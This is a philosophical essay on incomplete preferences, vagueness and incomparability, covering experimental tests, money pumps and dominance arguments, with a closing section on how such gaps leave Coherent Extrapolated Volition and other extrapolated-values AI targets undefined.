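Richard Brandt, in *A Theory of the Good and the Right* (1979), called a desire rational if it would survive "cognitive psychotherapy", in which a person repeatedly and vividly brings the relevant available information to mind. He thought this might weaken some desires, such as those that came from false beliefs or from going without something in childhood. If Nina wants to be a lawyer only because she is mistaken about what lawyers do, the therapy may remove that desire. But her love of playing and her wish for security could both survive, and the procedure doesn't guarantee that together they will favour one career.

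In a 1994 paper, *Full Information Accounts of Well-Being*, David Sobel asked how an idealised person would find out what very different lives are like. If descriptions aren't enough, she has to experience the lives herself. She could live them one after another and remember each, but her memories could change how she experiences the later lives. In one of Sobel's examples, an Amish person doesn't know what other options society offers. Someone who remembers a career in an orchestra can't experience that life as the Amish person does. She could instead forget each life before starting the next and recover all the memories at the end, but Sobel doubted that she could take them all in and judge them fairly.

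Connie Rosati argued in *Persons, Perspectives, and Full Information Accounts of the Good* (1995) that what people can appreciate depends on what they are like. Nina may have to be competitive to see what is good about life in a law firm, and being competitive could keep her from seeing what is good about playing second clarinet. If we changed her personality until she could appreciate both, she might form a clear preference, but the real Nina could ask why such a different person's preferences should matter to her.

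These objections cast doubt on whether "what Nina would want if she were fully informed" describes one definite set of wants. They don't show that law and music are incomparable, since they would arise even if one career were better by an exact amount. Someone who defends Brandt can reply that he asked only for available information, and that people often choose careers sensibly after reading about them and trying them for a few weeks. A reflector with only that much information could exist, but the less she has to know about each life, the less reason there is to expect that she could rank them all.

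### Finding an answer or making one

If Nina can't find a ranking, she may be able to create one by committing to one career. On Chang's account, she could commit to music while an equally well-informed twin committed to law, and neither would be mistaken. If committing were a way of discovering which career is better for someone like them, at least one of them would be wrong. So committing can make one career better for Nina from then on, but it doesn't settle which was better for her beforehand.

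Constructivists think that moral truths are just the results of reasoning in the right way. They may say that finding an answer is therefore the same as making one. But if Nina and her twin can both reason in the right way and reach opposite results, such reasoning doesn't establish a single truth about what a person in their situation should do.

A commitment also seems unable to settle what people owe each other. If the surgeon commits to saving as many lives as possible, this may give her another reason to operate. But her patient can point out that he made no such commitment and that the arm is his. A hospital rule that 1,000 lives are enough wouldn't settle the question either, because the surgeon could still ask whether the hospital was right.

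### Testing for incomplete preferences

Economists have tried to find out whether people's preferences have gaps. They call a person's preferences incomplete if, for some pair of options, she neither prefers one to the other nor is indifferent between them. This is hard to observe because a person who is made to choose will choose something. If she asks for a coin toss, she may be indifferent, want to spread her risk, or be unable to compare the options.

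Cettolin and Riedl (2019), in *Revealed preferences under uncertainty*, tried to separate the last two explanations. According to *Difficult Decisions* (Halevy, Walker-Jones and Zrill 2025), participants could bet on the colour of a ball from an urn containing an unknown mixture, take a lottery with known chances, or leave the choice between them to chance. About half showed a pattern of choices that people with complete preferences wouldn't show if they also followed a standard axiom about mixing bets with sure outcomes. A second experiment measured how much people would pay to leave the choice to chance. People who like randomising should be willing to pay a little for it, but people who can't rank the options need not be. Of the participants with the odd pattern, about half behaved as if their preferences were incomplete, about a third behaved as if they liked randomising, and the rest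 behaved in ways that fitted both explanations.

Nielsen and Rigotti recruited 639 participants online for their main experiment. Each made 50 comparisons between gambles on whether a dictionary's "word of the day" would be a verb. One gamble paid $11 for a verb and $9 otherwise, while another paid $2 for a verb and $14 otherwise. Participants could rank either gamble higher, rank them exactly the same, or answer "I don't know". To encourage honest answers, the experimenters used each person's rankings, ignoring every "I don't know", to estimate which gamble she would want in a further choice, and paid her accordingly.

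Thirty-nine percent of participants answered "I don't know" at least once, though such answers made up only about 3% of the total. Participants don't seem to have used the answer to express indifference. When people compared a gamble with itself, 93% ranked the two the same and fewer than 1% said they didn't know. They also tended to say "I don't know" about gambles that were further apart than the ones they ranked the same.

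Doubt about the odds doesn't explain much of it either. Of the participants who were unsure how likely a verb was, 43% used the answer at least once, but so did 36% of those who were sure. When Nielsen and Rigotti told about 300 new participants the exact odds, 37% used it, almost the same share as before. Apparently, these people didn't find the gambles hard to compare because they were missing the odds.

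When the participants had to choose, they reversed 14% of the strict preferences they had reported when they were free not to choose, and 95% of participants reversed at least one. Nielsen and Rigotti suggest that people have gaps they are unaware of, but allow that some reversals may be errors or the result of learning. Halevy and colleagues worry that the method gives someone who would rather randomise than take either gamble no way to convey this to the algorithm.

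Giving people a wider range of answers also reveals a lot of indifference. In *On the Elicitation of Weak Preferences*, Gerasimou (2021) let 138 laboratory participants choose more than one item from each of 50 menus of consumer goods. Most participants came close to choosing as utility maximisers would if they were indifferent between at least some of the goods. An experimenter who counted every failure to choose a single item as a gap would therefore find too many gaps.

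Halevy and colleagues designed a stricter test, in which people bet on which of two shapes is larger. Participants could choose a bet or randomise between the two. For each bet, they also reported how high a lottery's chance of winning would have to be for them to swap the bet for the lottery, and they could give a range instead of a single number. Suppose someone gives 45% to 55% for both bets and then randomises evenly between them. Even very flexible models of complete preferences can't explain these answers together. Many of the choices that departed from the standard model were of this kind, and the researchers attribute the randomising to a mixture of indifference, hedging and incomplete preferences. But everyone in the experiment preferred more money, so the only difficulty was telling which shape was larger. Measuring the shapes would have removed that difficulty, and ideal reflectors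 could make any measurements they needed.

A Dutch survey comes closer to Nina's choice. Burone and Decancq (2026), in *Incomplete Preferences, Well-Being Measurement, and the Identification of the Worst-Off*, asked 2,050 adults to compare their own lives with lives in which they had perfect health and social relations but less money. Someone with €1,800 a month would first consider living on €900. If she preferred that life, the next offer would be €450, and if she preferred her own, €1,350. The offers continued for up to ten rounds or until she answered "Don't know", which 26% of respondents did. Respondents took longer over the rounds in which they gave that answer, and people in worse health, for whom perfect health would be a bigger change, gave it more often. So did people who found the questions unclear, which suggests that some of them were confused. Burone and Decancq don't claim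 to know whether the cause was unfamiliar trade-offs, half-formed preferences or values that can't be measured against each other.

Each "Don't know" left a range of incomes that the respondent hadn't ranked against her own life. To compare people's well-being, Burone and Decancq had to turn each range into a single number. When they switched from the bottom of each range to the top, fewer than half of the people in the worst-off tenth stayed there. The researchers argue that no way of choosing the number is neutral. Someone who used such a rule to complete her own preferences during ideal reflection would also be making a further judgement about value.

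All this is weak evidence about ideal reflectors. Nielsen and Rigotti's participants took about ten seconds on average to answer "I don't know", and some of them might have formed a preference if they had thought for longer. Others may have used a rule of thumb to avoid answering "I don't know", and would have found more gaps if they had thought harder. *Ever since Ellsberg* (2026) also reports choices under uncertainty in which preferences appear both incomplete and intransitive. A reflector who made no errors would presumably get rid of the cycles, but it's hard to predict whether she would then rank more options or fewer.

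Most of these experiments are also about money, and even a complete set of preferences over gambles wouldn't settle whether the surgeon may take the arm. *Internal Pluralism and the Limits of Pairwise Comparisons* (2026) discusses a moral choice in which a participant had to give a kidney to either someone who would live ten more years and had one dependent or someone who would live twenty more years and had none. The paper argues that forced answers make people who are torn or indifferent look decisive, and considers letting them report conflict and indifference separately. But a participant who reported conflict might resemble Carla, who couldn't decide about the father's thirty seconds, or Dev, who thought there was no right answer. Further reflection might lead Carla to a verdict or to Dev's view.

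## Whether one can choose rationally while the gaps remain

Some philosophers argue that fully coherent preferences must be complete, because incomplete preferences either expose people to needless losses or conflict with very plausible principles about risk. If these arguments work, Nina would be making a mistake if she finished reflecting with any gaps in her preferences, including the one between law and music. If they fail, she could leave those gaps open and still choose a career sensibly.

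### Two offers on successive days

Broome illustrates the problem with Sartre's student. On Monday the student can stay with his mother or travel to Britain by a fairly safe route. Neither option is determinately better, and he stays. By Tuesday that route has closed, and he can stay or take a more dangerous one. Again neither option is determinately better, and this time he goes. Neither choice seems wrong, but he has ended up on the dangerous route when he could have taken the safe one. If he had faced all three options at once, he plainly ought not to have chosen the dangerous route.

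If the student knows on Monday what Tuesday will bring, he can plan ahead. Staying on Monday and leaving on Tuesday is worse than leaving on Monday, so he can rule out that plan. But he also has to stick to the plan he makes. On Tuesday the safe route is gone, and of the two remaining options, leaving is not worse than staying. Broome once thought that the student's only protection was psychological, because people tend to keep the intentions they form. He later added that it is irrational to drop an intention without thinking about it. This protection is still weak, because a student who reconsiders may rationally change his mind.

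A commitment of the kind Chang describes could help. If the student commits himself to his mother on Monday, staying may become better than either route, and leaving on Tuesday would then be a mistake. But he may have stayed without committing himself to anything, and even a person with many commitments can find that they don't decide between two options.

Rabinowicz thinks the student does go wrong. In his view, the student may prefer staying to the safe route, or the dangerous route to staying, but not both. Since he must also prefer the safe route to the dangerous one, having both preferences would make his preferences circular. Broome asks why circular preferences are impermissible. If the reason is that they lead people to bad outcomes like the student's, that shows only that his problem is common. Rabinowicz also suggests that to prefer one thing to another is to favour it more, and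 that favouring more can't be circular. But then a careful student who makes both choices must have changed his mind overnight, and people may rationally do that.

The student could instead remember his past choices and never take an option that is worse than one he has turned down. This rule would keep him at home on Tuesday, but Broome doesn't think he has to follow it. Suppose that on Monday the safe route was almost good enough to be determinately better than staying. By Tuesday the student regrets having stayed, and he can reverse that decision only by taking the dangerous route. Broome finds nothing wrong with taking it, even though it is worse than the safe route. If the student followed the rule, he would have to stick with a choice that he now thinks was probably a mistake.

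Broome's own answer relies on his view that incomparability is vagueness. On every precisification of "better", the safe route is better than the dangerous one. So on any precisification where the safe route isn't better than staying, staying is better than the dangerous route. Either way, the student chose a worse option on one of the two days. By supervaluation, it is determinately true that he acted impermissibly on Monday or on Tuesday, though it is normally unsettled which. Vagueness also makes permissibility a matter of degree. If the safe route was nearly determinately better than staying, most of the fault lies in Monday's choice.

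Elson has argued for a stronger conclusion. It seems that the student ought not to stay on Monday and then take the dangerous route on Tuesday. Once Monday is over, he can't change the fact that he stayed, so it seems to follow that he ought not to leave. Broome answers with a different case, in which both routes are determinately better than staying and the safe route is still better than the dangerous one. If the student wrongly stays on Monday, he certainly ought to leave on Tuesday, because that is the best way left to correct his mistake. So a requirement that covers both choices may lapse once he has made the first one.

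Broome can therefore say that the student did something wrong, but not that he ought to have stayed at home on Tuesday. People who think that neither option was better could reach a similar verdict by adding a rule against pairs of choices that lead to something worse than the person could have had. Broome doesn't need such a rule, because his verdict follows from the vagueness of "better" and the assumption that the student ought not to choose a worse option.

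### Money pumps

A money pump is a series of trades, each acceptable to the person making it, that leaves her with less than she had at the start. The usual example involves circular preferences. Someone who prefers Y to X, Z to Y and X to Z will trade X for Y and then Y for Z, and end up with Z, which she likes less than X.

Nina can lose in a similar way. Suppose she holds a contract for L+, the law job with the extra $500. She may swap it for M, the place in the orchestra, because neither is better. She may then swap M for L, the same law job without the $500. Complete preferences would have prevented this. If she preferred L+ to M, she would refuse the first swap. If she didn't, she would consider M at least as good as L+ and therefore better than L, so she would refuse the second.

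Johan Gustafsson defends completeness with an argument of this kind in his book *Money-Pump Arguments* (2022). He argues that rational preferences shouldn't allow someone who foresees every trade to end up with something worse than she could have kept. One reply is that Nina's preferences allow the loss but don't force it. Someone with circular preferences prefers each trade to refusing it, so she has to act against her preferences to escape, whereas Nina can turn down either swap without acting against any of hers. In *Stochastic Dominance for Incomplete Preferences*, Francis and Gustafsson (2025) acknowledge that money pumps against incomplete preferences need more assumptions than the best ones against circular preferences.

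The extra assumption is roughly that if each step is permissible on its own, the whole series is permissible too. This isn't true in general. Someone with two free evenings before an exam may take either off but not both, so if she has taken the first off, she has to study on the second. Nina's second swap might similarly be impermissible because she has already given up L+. Broome's example of the regretful student makes it doubtful that past choices always matter in this way, but Nina can avoid the loss, which is all the reply to Gustafsson requires.

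Even a successful money-pump argument would show only that Nina needs some ranking. She and her twin could adopt opposite rankings and both be safe from exploitation, so having a complete ranking wouldn't settle which career is better. It also wouldn't remove genuine dilemmas. The rescuer has already ranked her two options as equally good, but she may still owe a rescue to both Leo and Max.

### A dollar in the left-hand box

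Caspar Hare's *Take the Sugar* (2010) raises a different problem that involves only one choice. A fair coin toss determines which of Nina's contracts goes into the left-hand box and which into the right. Whichever way the coin lands, someone adds a dollar to the left-hand box. Nina can have either box but can't look inside. The table also includes a third box for use later in the argument.

| | Heads | Tails |
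|---|---|---|
| Left-hand box | law + $1 | music + $1 |
| Right-hand box | music | law |
| Right-hand box with the coin reversed | law | music |

It seems obvious that she should take the left-hand box. Both boxes give her an even chance of each career, and the left-hand one adds a dollar. The general principle is Stochastic Dominance, which Francis and Gustafsson state roughly as follows:

*Prefer gamble G to gamble H if, for every possible outcome of either, G is at least as likely as H to give you something you like at least as much, and for some outcome it is more likely to.*

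But if the coin landed heads, Nina is choosing between law with an extra dollar and music, and she doesn't prefer either. If it landed tails, she is choosing between music with an extra dollar and law, and again she has no preference. So she knows in advance that the left-hand box doesn't contain anything she prefers to what is in the other one. This supports a principle called Statewise Maximality:

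*If you may rationally have no preference for G's outcome over H's, however things turn out, then you may rationally have no preference for G over H.*

Hare cautiously sided with the left-hand box. In *Parity, Prospects, and Predominance*, Doody (2019) describes Hare's favoured rule as choosing the option with the best prospects, meaning the best spread of probabilities over possible outcomes. Doody thinks critics have been too quick to reject this rule for violating principles like Statewise Maximality, but argues that it has worse problems.

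One argument for Statewise Maximality is that Nina may defer to a better-informed version of herself. If she knew how the coin had landed, she wouldn't prefer the left-hand box, so she needn't prefer it now. Francis and Gustafsson answer that people can't always defer like this. Suppose one ticket pays a dollar on heads and another pays a dollar on tails. Nina knows she won't be indifferent between them once she learns the result, but she should be indifferent now. Anyone who says she may defer about a lack of preference but not about a lack of indifference has to explain why the two cases differ.

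In a 2014 paper on parity, Schoenfield argues instead that what ultimately matters is the outcome a person gets. Since the left-hand box can't get Nina a better outcome, she has no need to prefer it. Francis and Gustafsson agree that outcomes are what matter, but they consider the features that make Nina care about those outcomes. Law pays more and music is more fulfilling. On heads, the left-hand box is ahead on money by the difference in pay plus a dollar, and on tails it is behind by the difference minus a dollar. The right-hand box offers more fulfilment on heads and the left-hand box offers more on tails, by the same amount, so fulfilment cancels out and money favours the left-hand box.

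If we count every result on which Nina has no preference as neutral, we also get preferences that go round in a circle. Suppose she can choose between three gambles on the roll of a die:

| | 1 or 2 | 3 or 4 | 5 or 6 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gamble 1 | L+ | M | L |
| Gamble 2 | L | L+ | M |
| Gamble 3 | M | L | L+ |

Gamble 1 is better than gamble 2 if the die shows 1 or 2, and on other rolls Nina has no preference between them. In the same way, gamble 2 is better than gamble 3 on some rolls, and gamble 3 is better than gamble 1 on some rolls, with no preference on the rest. This undermines the idea that a result can be ignored if Nina has no preference about it. It doesn't refute Statewise Maximality, which only says that she may have no preference.

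Francis and Gustafsson also have a direct argument for the left-hand box. Call someone "coin-flip indifferent" between two outcomes if she doesn't mind which of them comes with heads and which with tails. Imagine a job so terrible that it is worse than law and worse than music in every way Nina cares about. She is presumably coin-flip indifferent between law and the terrible job, and between music and the terrible job. Now consider four gambles on three equally likely results:

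| | Result 1 | Result 2 | Result 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| G1 | law | music | terrible |
| G2 | terrible | music | law |
| G3 | music | terrible | law |
| G4 | music | law | terrible |

Each gamble differs from the one above it only in swapping the terrible job with one of the careers. Under the Sure-Thing Principle, we can ignore results on which two gambles give the same outcome. So Nina should be indifferent between each gamble and the next, and by transitivity between G1 and G4. These two give the same outcome on the third result, so we can ignore it and conclude that she is coin-flip indifferent between law and music.

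She should therefore be indifferent between the right-hand box and the same box with the coin reversed. The left-hand box is better than the reversed one by a dollar however the coin lands, so it is also better than the right-hand box.

A supporter of Statewise Maximality could object that coin-flip indifference already assumes that only the chances matter. Francis and Gustafsson reply that they assume this only for outcomes Nina can fully compare, and that denying it even there would mean giving up almost all reasoning from chances. This seems right, and it means Nina can choose sensibly between the boxes without ranking the careers. Hare's case would be an argument for completeness only if both principles were true.

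### A gamble can be better when none of its outcomes is

Lederman (2023), in *Incompleteness, Independence, and Negative Dominance*, studies a weaker principle than the one that caused trouble for the left-hand box:

*Negative Dominance: if you prefer one lottery to another, you prefer some possible outcome of the first to some possible outcome of the second.*

If preferences are complete, no sensible theory violates Negative Dominance, because that would mean preferring a lottery whose best outcome is no better than the worst outcome of the other. Negative Dominance also doesn't rule out preferring the left-hand box, because Nina prefers one of its possible outcomes, law with the extra dollar, to a possible outcome of the other box, plain law.

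Lederman shows that if preferences are incomplete in a fairly ordinary way, Negative Dominance conflicts with a standard axiom called Independence. Under Independence, one lottery is at least as good as another if and only if it remains so when you mix both with the same chance of something else. In Lederman's example, a person wants more apples and more oranges but has no view about some trades between them. She prefers neither (4, −2), which means gaining four apples and losing two oranges, nor (−2, 4) to what she has now. She is also neutral about risk when only one kind of fruit is at stake.

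1. An even chance of gaining or losing four apples is exactly as good as her present holdings. The same is true of oranges.
2. By Independence, an equal chance of (4, 0), (−4, 0), (0, 4) and (0, −4) is also exactly as good as her present holdings.
3. Improve (−4, 0) to (−4, 4) and (0, −4) to (4, −4). By Independence, the new lottery is better than her present holdings.
4. In this lottery, (4, 0) and (4, −4) differ only in oranges, so an even chance of the two is exactly as good as (4, −2). Likewise, an even chance of (0, 4) and (−4, 4) is exactly as good as (−2, 4).
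5. By Independence, an even chance of (4, −2) and (−2, 4) is better than her present holdings.

Negative Dominance rules this out, because she doesn't prefer either outcome to what she has. The intuition, as Lederman puts it, is that "the consumer will not take the lottery home with them", only one of its outcomes.

Lederman doesn't conclude that preferences must be complete, and describes a consistent theory that allows incomplete preferences. The theory keeps Negative Dominance and Stochastic Dominance but gives up Independence. People who reject Independence for other reasons often say that a person may care about how badly a gamble could turn out. Lederman doesn't see how that would explain the failures of Independence in this theory, and says that these failures need a new justification.

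Francis and Gustafsson think we should give up Negative Dominance instead. Say you have a job offer with a choice of two packages. The plain one pays $160,000 with 35 days of holiday. The mystery package is an even chance of $100,000 with 55 days or $200,000 with 5 days. On average the mystery package gives you $150,000 and 30 days, less of both than the plain one. If each extra dollar and each extra day is always worth the same to you, you would presumably prefer the plain package, even if you wouldn't prefer it to either possible outcome of the mystery package. Negative Dominance rules out that combination of preferences. Someone who insists on it seems to care more about her overall ranking of the packages than about the money and time that make them worth having.

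### Two people and one coin

In *Share the Sugar* (2024), later retitled *A Dominance Argument Against Incompleteness*, Tarsney, Lederman and Spears use Negative Dominance to argue against incomparability itself. Their version of the principle is about which lotteries and outcomes are better, not about what a person prefers. Suppose L and M are incomparable lives, L+ is a slightly better version of L, and a coin toss will decide the lives of Nina and her twin.

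| | Heads | Tails |
|---|---|---|
| Lottery 1 | Nina L, twin M | Nina M, twin L |
| Lottery 2 | Nina L+, twin L+ | Nina M, twin M |

Each twin should prefer lottery 2, which gives her an even chance of L+ or M instead of an even chance of L or M. So lottery 2 seems better overall. Tarsney and colleagues rely here on a principle they call Personal Good:

*Suppose everyone has the same chance of existing in both lotteries. If, for each person and each life, one lottery gives that person at least as great a chance of a life at least that good, it is at least as good overall. If it also gives someone a greater chance of this for some life, it is better overall.*

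But no outcome of lottery 2 seems better than any outcome of lottery 1. If L and M are incomparable for each twin, it is hard to see why one twin getting L and the other M should be better or worse than both getting the same, and a small improvement to L shouldn't change this. Negative Dominance then implies that lottery 2 is not better. So if both principles are true, L and M can't be incomparable. The argument also works if M stands for never existing, so it counts against theories on which adding a person can make a world incomparable with the original.

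One might object that two L+ lives are better than one L and one M, because one twin does better and the other doesn't do worse. Tarsney and colleagues answer that this reasoning leads to circles. We can see how from the gambles on the die if we let each column stand for a person instead of a roll.

Both principles are open to doubt. Someone who cares about equality may already reject Personal Good, because it ignores how equal the twins' lives turn out to be. And even if every life has an exact value, the two principles conflict when there are infinitely many possible outcomes. Tarsney and colleagues describe a lottery in which each possible person, if she exists, is twice as likely to have a good life as a bad one. Each possible population consists of groups of 1, 2, 4, 8 and so on, up to some last group. The last group has bad lives and everyone else has good ones, so there is always exactly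 one more bad life than good lives. Swapping the good and bad lives makes the lottery worse for each person but guarantees a better total. So at least one of the principles isn't true in every case.

Tarsney and colleagues think that believers in incomparability would do best to give up Negative Dominance. They suggest a weaker principle, on which one lottery is better than another only if, on every admissible way of completing the rankings, some outcome of the first is better than some outcome of the second. Lottery 2 meets this condition, because two L+ lives are better than one of each if L is at least as good as M, and two M lives are better than one of each if M is better than L. This fits Broome's view, on which it can be determinate that some outcome of lottery 2 is better without being determinate which.

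Raz and Chang can't explain lottery 2 in quite this way, because they deny that either life is better. But they can say that what matters is how each twin's life goes, and that a ranking of whole outcomes is a summary that leaves some of this out. People who accept Statewise Maximality, including Schoenfield, are in a harder position, because that principle is stronger than Negative Dominance and they can't keep it if they give up Negative Dominance.

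All these arguments assume that a person could have incomplete preferences. Dorr, Nebel and Zuehl deny this in *Consequences of comparability* (2021), arguing that everyone's preferences are complete, even those of irrational people. To prefer tea to coffee is to like tea more, and they think that Comparability applies to "like" as it does to "good". Irish speakers even express this preference with "better", saying that tea "is better with me" than coffee. On this view, Nina may think she has no preference when she just doesn't know what it is. But "more" is also transitive, so the same argument implies that nobody has ever had circular preferences. Dorr and colleagues accept this, though many decision theorists think that experiments have shown otherwise. Even if Dorr and colleagues are right, it may be vague which career Nina likes more, and she still has to choose.

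### Three rules for an unsettled choice

J. Robert G. Williams discusses choices of this kind in *Decision-Making under Indeterminacy* (2014). His main example is someone deciding what is in her own interest when it is indeterminate whether she will survive to enjoy the results. If she will survive, she should save money for later, and if not, she should spend it now. Williams thinks a rational person settles such questions arbitrarily. She treats one resolution of the indeterminacy as correct and does what would be best if it were, and her later choices have to fit the one she has made.

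This would give Sartre's student the protection that Broome couldn't. If he stays on Monday, he has adopted a ranking on which staying is at least as good as the safe route. Staying is therefore better than the dangerous route, so he ought to stay on Tuesday too. But he has to stand by an arbitrary choice, even if he comes to regret it.

A person could follow any of three simple rules. The first is to do what is best on some precisification. The second is to average each option's value over all the precisifications and choose the highest average. The third is more permissive and rules out only options that are worse than some single alternative on every precisification. Suppose "better career" has just two precisifications, one giving more weight to security and the other to music, and Nina can also combine part-time legal work with evening concerts. The scores are invented.

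| Option | Security-first | Music-first | Best on some? | Highest average? | Avoids being worse on all? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Law | 10 | 2 | yes | no (6) | yes |
| Music | 2 | 10 | yes | no (6) | yes |
| Half of each | 7 | 7 | no | yes (7) | yes |
| Half of each, lower pay | 5 | 6 | no | no (5.5) | no |

The rules differ on the compromise. On each precisification some full-time career is better than half of each, so if Broome is right, half of each is determinately not Nina's best option. Someone who thinks she ought to do what is best should then tell her not to take it, even though it is unsettled which career she ought to take instead. Williams points out that his account discourages hedging in this way. Many people would find the compromise sensible. Raz and Chang can agree with them if it is neither better nor worse than a full-time career, and the permissive rule then allows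 it.

Averaging favours the compromise, but it requires a common scale. If we multiply all the music-first scores by ten, each precisification still ranks the options the same way, but music now has the highest average. An epistemicist can treat the weights as probabilities, because she thinks one precisification is correct but doesn't know which. If no precisification is correct, it is unclear what the weights would measure. Averaging also produces a complete ranking, so it fills the gaps rather than letting us choose while they remain.

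All three rules favour the left-hand box, since on every precisification it is worth slightly more on average than the right-hand one. The rules again give different results for the student. If he averages, he won't make both of his choices, but the other two rules permit each choice unless he adds something like Williams's requirement about the past.

The problem may be avoidable when the question is what is permissible rather than what is best. Taking the arm to save 500 people is permissible on the lowest of the surgeon's three cut-offs and wrong on the other two. If morality never requires her to take the arm, leaving it alone is permissible on all three, and so determinately permissible. The father in the park also has a determinately permissible option, which is to look up sooner.

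But perhaps the surgeon has a duty to take the arm once enough lives are at stake. Then she ought to operate if the line is drawn at the lowest cut-off, and ought not to if it is drawn at any of the others, so neither choice is determinately permissible. Williams's approach would let her pick a cut-off arbitrarily, as Nina might pick a career, but the man who loses his arm could fairly object that the choice wasn't hers to make. To average across the cut-offs, she would have to say how much worse it is to wrongly take an arm than to wrongly let 500 people die. The permissive rule allows her to do either.

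## What the gaps leave undefined in an extrapolated-values target

Some AI researchers have asked what goal to give a system powerful enough to shape everyone's future. One answer is an extrapolated-values target, under which the system pursues whatever people would want or value after ideal reflection. That way, nobody has to write down the correct morality in advance. But if ideal reflection leaves a question open, the target doesn't specify what the system should do about it.

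### Fred and the diamond

Yudkowsky made the best-known proposal of this kind in *Coherent Extrapolated Volition* (2004), while planning how to build a safe superintelligence. He imagines Fred, who wants a diamond and asks for box A because he thinks the diamond is there. The diamond is in box B, so someone who gives Fred box A does what he asked without helping him. In Yudkowsky's terms, Fred decides to take box A, but his "volition" is to have box B.

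Working out Fred's volition may take more than giving him facts. Suppose he wants to kill Steve out of hatred, but he also believes that hatred never justifies killing and hopes to become someone who hates nobody. Yudkowsky wouldn't count killing Steve as part of Fred's volition, because a less hateful Fred would be horrified at the idea.

Coherent extrapolated volition, or CEV, applies this to everyone. The system predicts what people would want if they knew more, thought faster, were more like the people they wish they were, and had grown up further together. It then acts where their wishes "cohere rather than interfere". A strong, clear preference held by 10% of people might outweigh a weak, confused one held by 60%, so this isn't a majority vote. Yudkowsky also wanted the system to require more agreement before steering humanity towards one particular future than before steering it away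 from one.

Unlike Firth's ideal observer, who is impartial by definition, the people in CEV start with their actual characters and attachments, and they influence one another as they improve. Arbital's *Coherent extrapolated volition (alignment target)*, a later explanation of the idea, warns against trying CEV with the first advanced AI anyone builds, partly because even a phrase like "know more" is complicated and depends on values.

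### Spread, muddle and distance

Yudkowsky names three things that make an extrapolated wish harder to act on, though he calls the terms ad hoc and expected to replace them. Spread is unpredictability, as when Fred has a 30% chance of wanting a banana tomorrow. Muddle is inconsistency, as when Fred wouldn't want a banana once he got one, but would complain indignantly if he didn't get one. Distance is how hard it would be to explain the extrapolated wish to Fred as he is now, and it ranges from short, for wishes he would readily agree with, to long, for wishes he would find incomprehensible.

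A question can be open without any of these. Suppose the system extrapolates Nina a thousand times, and each time she concludes that neither law nor music is the better career. Her conclusion is predictable and consistent, and the present-day Nina already agrees with it, but it gives a system designed to help her no reason to favour either career. Similarly, if everyone's extrapolated self agreed that no answer to the amputation question is determinately correct, their views would fully cohere, but the system would still have no basis for deciding whether to permit the amputation.

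Spread appears if the extrapolation continues until Nina chooses. If Chang is right about commitment, some of the thousand Ninas will commit to law and others to music. But spread is a poor sign of incomparability, because the results would also vary if one career were clearly better but Nina's judgement depended on unpredictable chance events.

Muddle seems closer to genuine dilemmas, because Yudkowsky's definition includes cases of "damned if you do and damned if you don't". But in the banana example, what Fred wants depends on what he gets, while Sophie wants both her children to live whichever one she loses. Her duties are also consistent by Marcus's definition, since she could have fulfilled them both if there had been no guard. How we classify her matters because Yudkowsky's rules give opposition less weight if it is muddled. If there are genuine dilemmas and we class them as muddle,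 people who recognise one would lose influence for seeing their situation correctly.

Dilemmas also create a problem that more agreement wouldn't solve. Suppose everyone's extrapolated self believed that the rescuer ought to save Leo and also that she ought to save Max. Their wishes would cohere on each rescue, but a system in her place couldn't carry out both.

Distance matters most if epistemicism is true. Williamson allowed that a far greater mind than ours might know where a boundary lies, and Yudkowsky's "thought faster" covers thinking with more neurons. So if the system extrapolated the surgeon far enough, she might discover the exact number of lives that justifies taking the arm, though her present self probably wouldn't understand how she knew.

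Yudkowsky imagines an 80% chance that our unimaginably distant future selves would attach enormous value to cheesecake, for reasons we can't comprehend. He thinks this may not justify filling people's lives with cheesecake, but probably does justify stopping anyone from destroying the cheesecakes we have. By the same reasoning, if a vastly improved surgeon said that 412 lives are enough to justify amputating, the system could treat this as a warning against closing off the possibility, but not as an instruction to amputate.

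Yudkowsky's three terms therefore don't cover vagueness or incomparability, and muddle covers dilemmas badly. His advice about what the system should do is more useful. Where humanity's course is unpredictable, he wanted it to leave options open and wait for people to decide. If spread and muddle made the whole problem too chaotic, he wanted it to leave the problem pending rather than guess, and to call a programmer, suspend itself, or shut down in a controlled way.

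He later explained that "coherent" meant the system should act only on the parts of a person's extrapolated wishes that fit together, not that all of them must. Where the extrapolation could have several outcomes, the system should keep good-enough options open and not decide between them. This remark also applies to vague and incomparable options, because it doesn't depend on why there is no single answer.

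Arbital similarly advises that the system ignore places where extrapolated wishes fail to cohere. For example, nearly everyone would want not to be turned into paperclips, so the system should prevent that, but people may never agree about pizza toppings, so it should leave those alone. If the wishes cohere nowhere, the designers have probably chosen a silly way to extrapolate and should think again. (They can't do this many times, because the first version to pass might be the first whose flaws nobody could see.) Ignoring disagreement is good advice about pizza, because people can choose their own toppings and the stakes are low.

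### Ten billion people or a hundred billion

Open questions can also concern the whole future. Suppose ideal reflection led everyone to agree on how to compare futures of different sizes. They give each life a number for how well it goes and subtract *c*, the level at which adding a life makes the world neither better nor worse. Then they add up the results. If everyone in a future is equally well off, its value is

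population × (welfare − *c*).

Suppose also that *c* is vague, and that every value from 0 to 10 is an admissible way to make it precise. Broome has argued that there is a neutral level for adding lives and that it is vague. The formula and figures are only an illustration, and ideal reflectors might prefer a different theory. The table gives populations and total values in billions.

| Future | Population | Welfare | Value if *c* = 0 | Value if *c* = 4 | Value if *c* = 5 | Value if *c* = 10 |
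|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 10 | 80 | 800 | 760 | 750 | 700 |
| A+ | 10 | 81 | 810 | 770 | 760 | 710 |
| B | 100 | 12 | 1,200 | 800 | 700 | 200 |
| D | 10 | 70 | 700 | 660 | 650 | 600 |

A is better than D by 100 for every value of *c*. B is better than A only if 1,200 − 100*c* is greater than 800 − 10*c*, that is, if *c* is below about 4.4. Raising welfare in A from 80 to 81 lowers that threshold only to about 4.3. So the target rules out D if A is available, but it doesn't rank A against B, even after a small improvement to A. Nina's choice of career followed the same pattern when the law firm offered another $500.

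These futures aren't nearly tied. If *c* is 0, B is worth 1.5 times as much as A, and if *c* is 10, A is worth 3.5 times as much as B. Welfare in A would have to rise above 120 for A to be better on every value of *c*. If A stays fixed, the comparison is unsettled for any level of welfare in B between 8 and 17.

The vagueness can also hide a clear loss. Start with D, where the same number of people are each 10 units worse off than in A, and add 20 billion people with welfare of 8. It is unsettled whether adding any one of these lives makes the world better or worse. The enlarged future has a value of 860 − 30*c*, which is more than A's if *c* is below 3. It is therefore no longer determinately worse than A, although the first 10 billion people are still 10 units worse off. A system that avoided only determinately worse futures could impose this loss as long as it also created the extra people.

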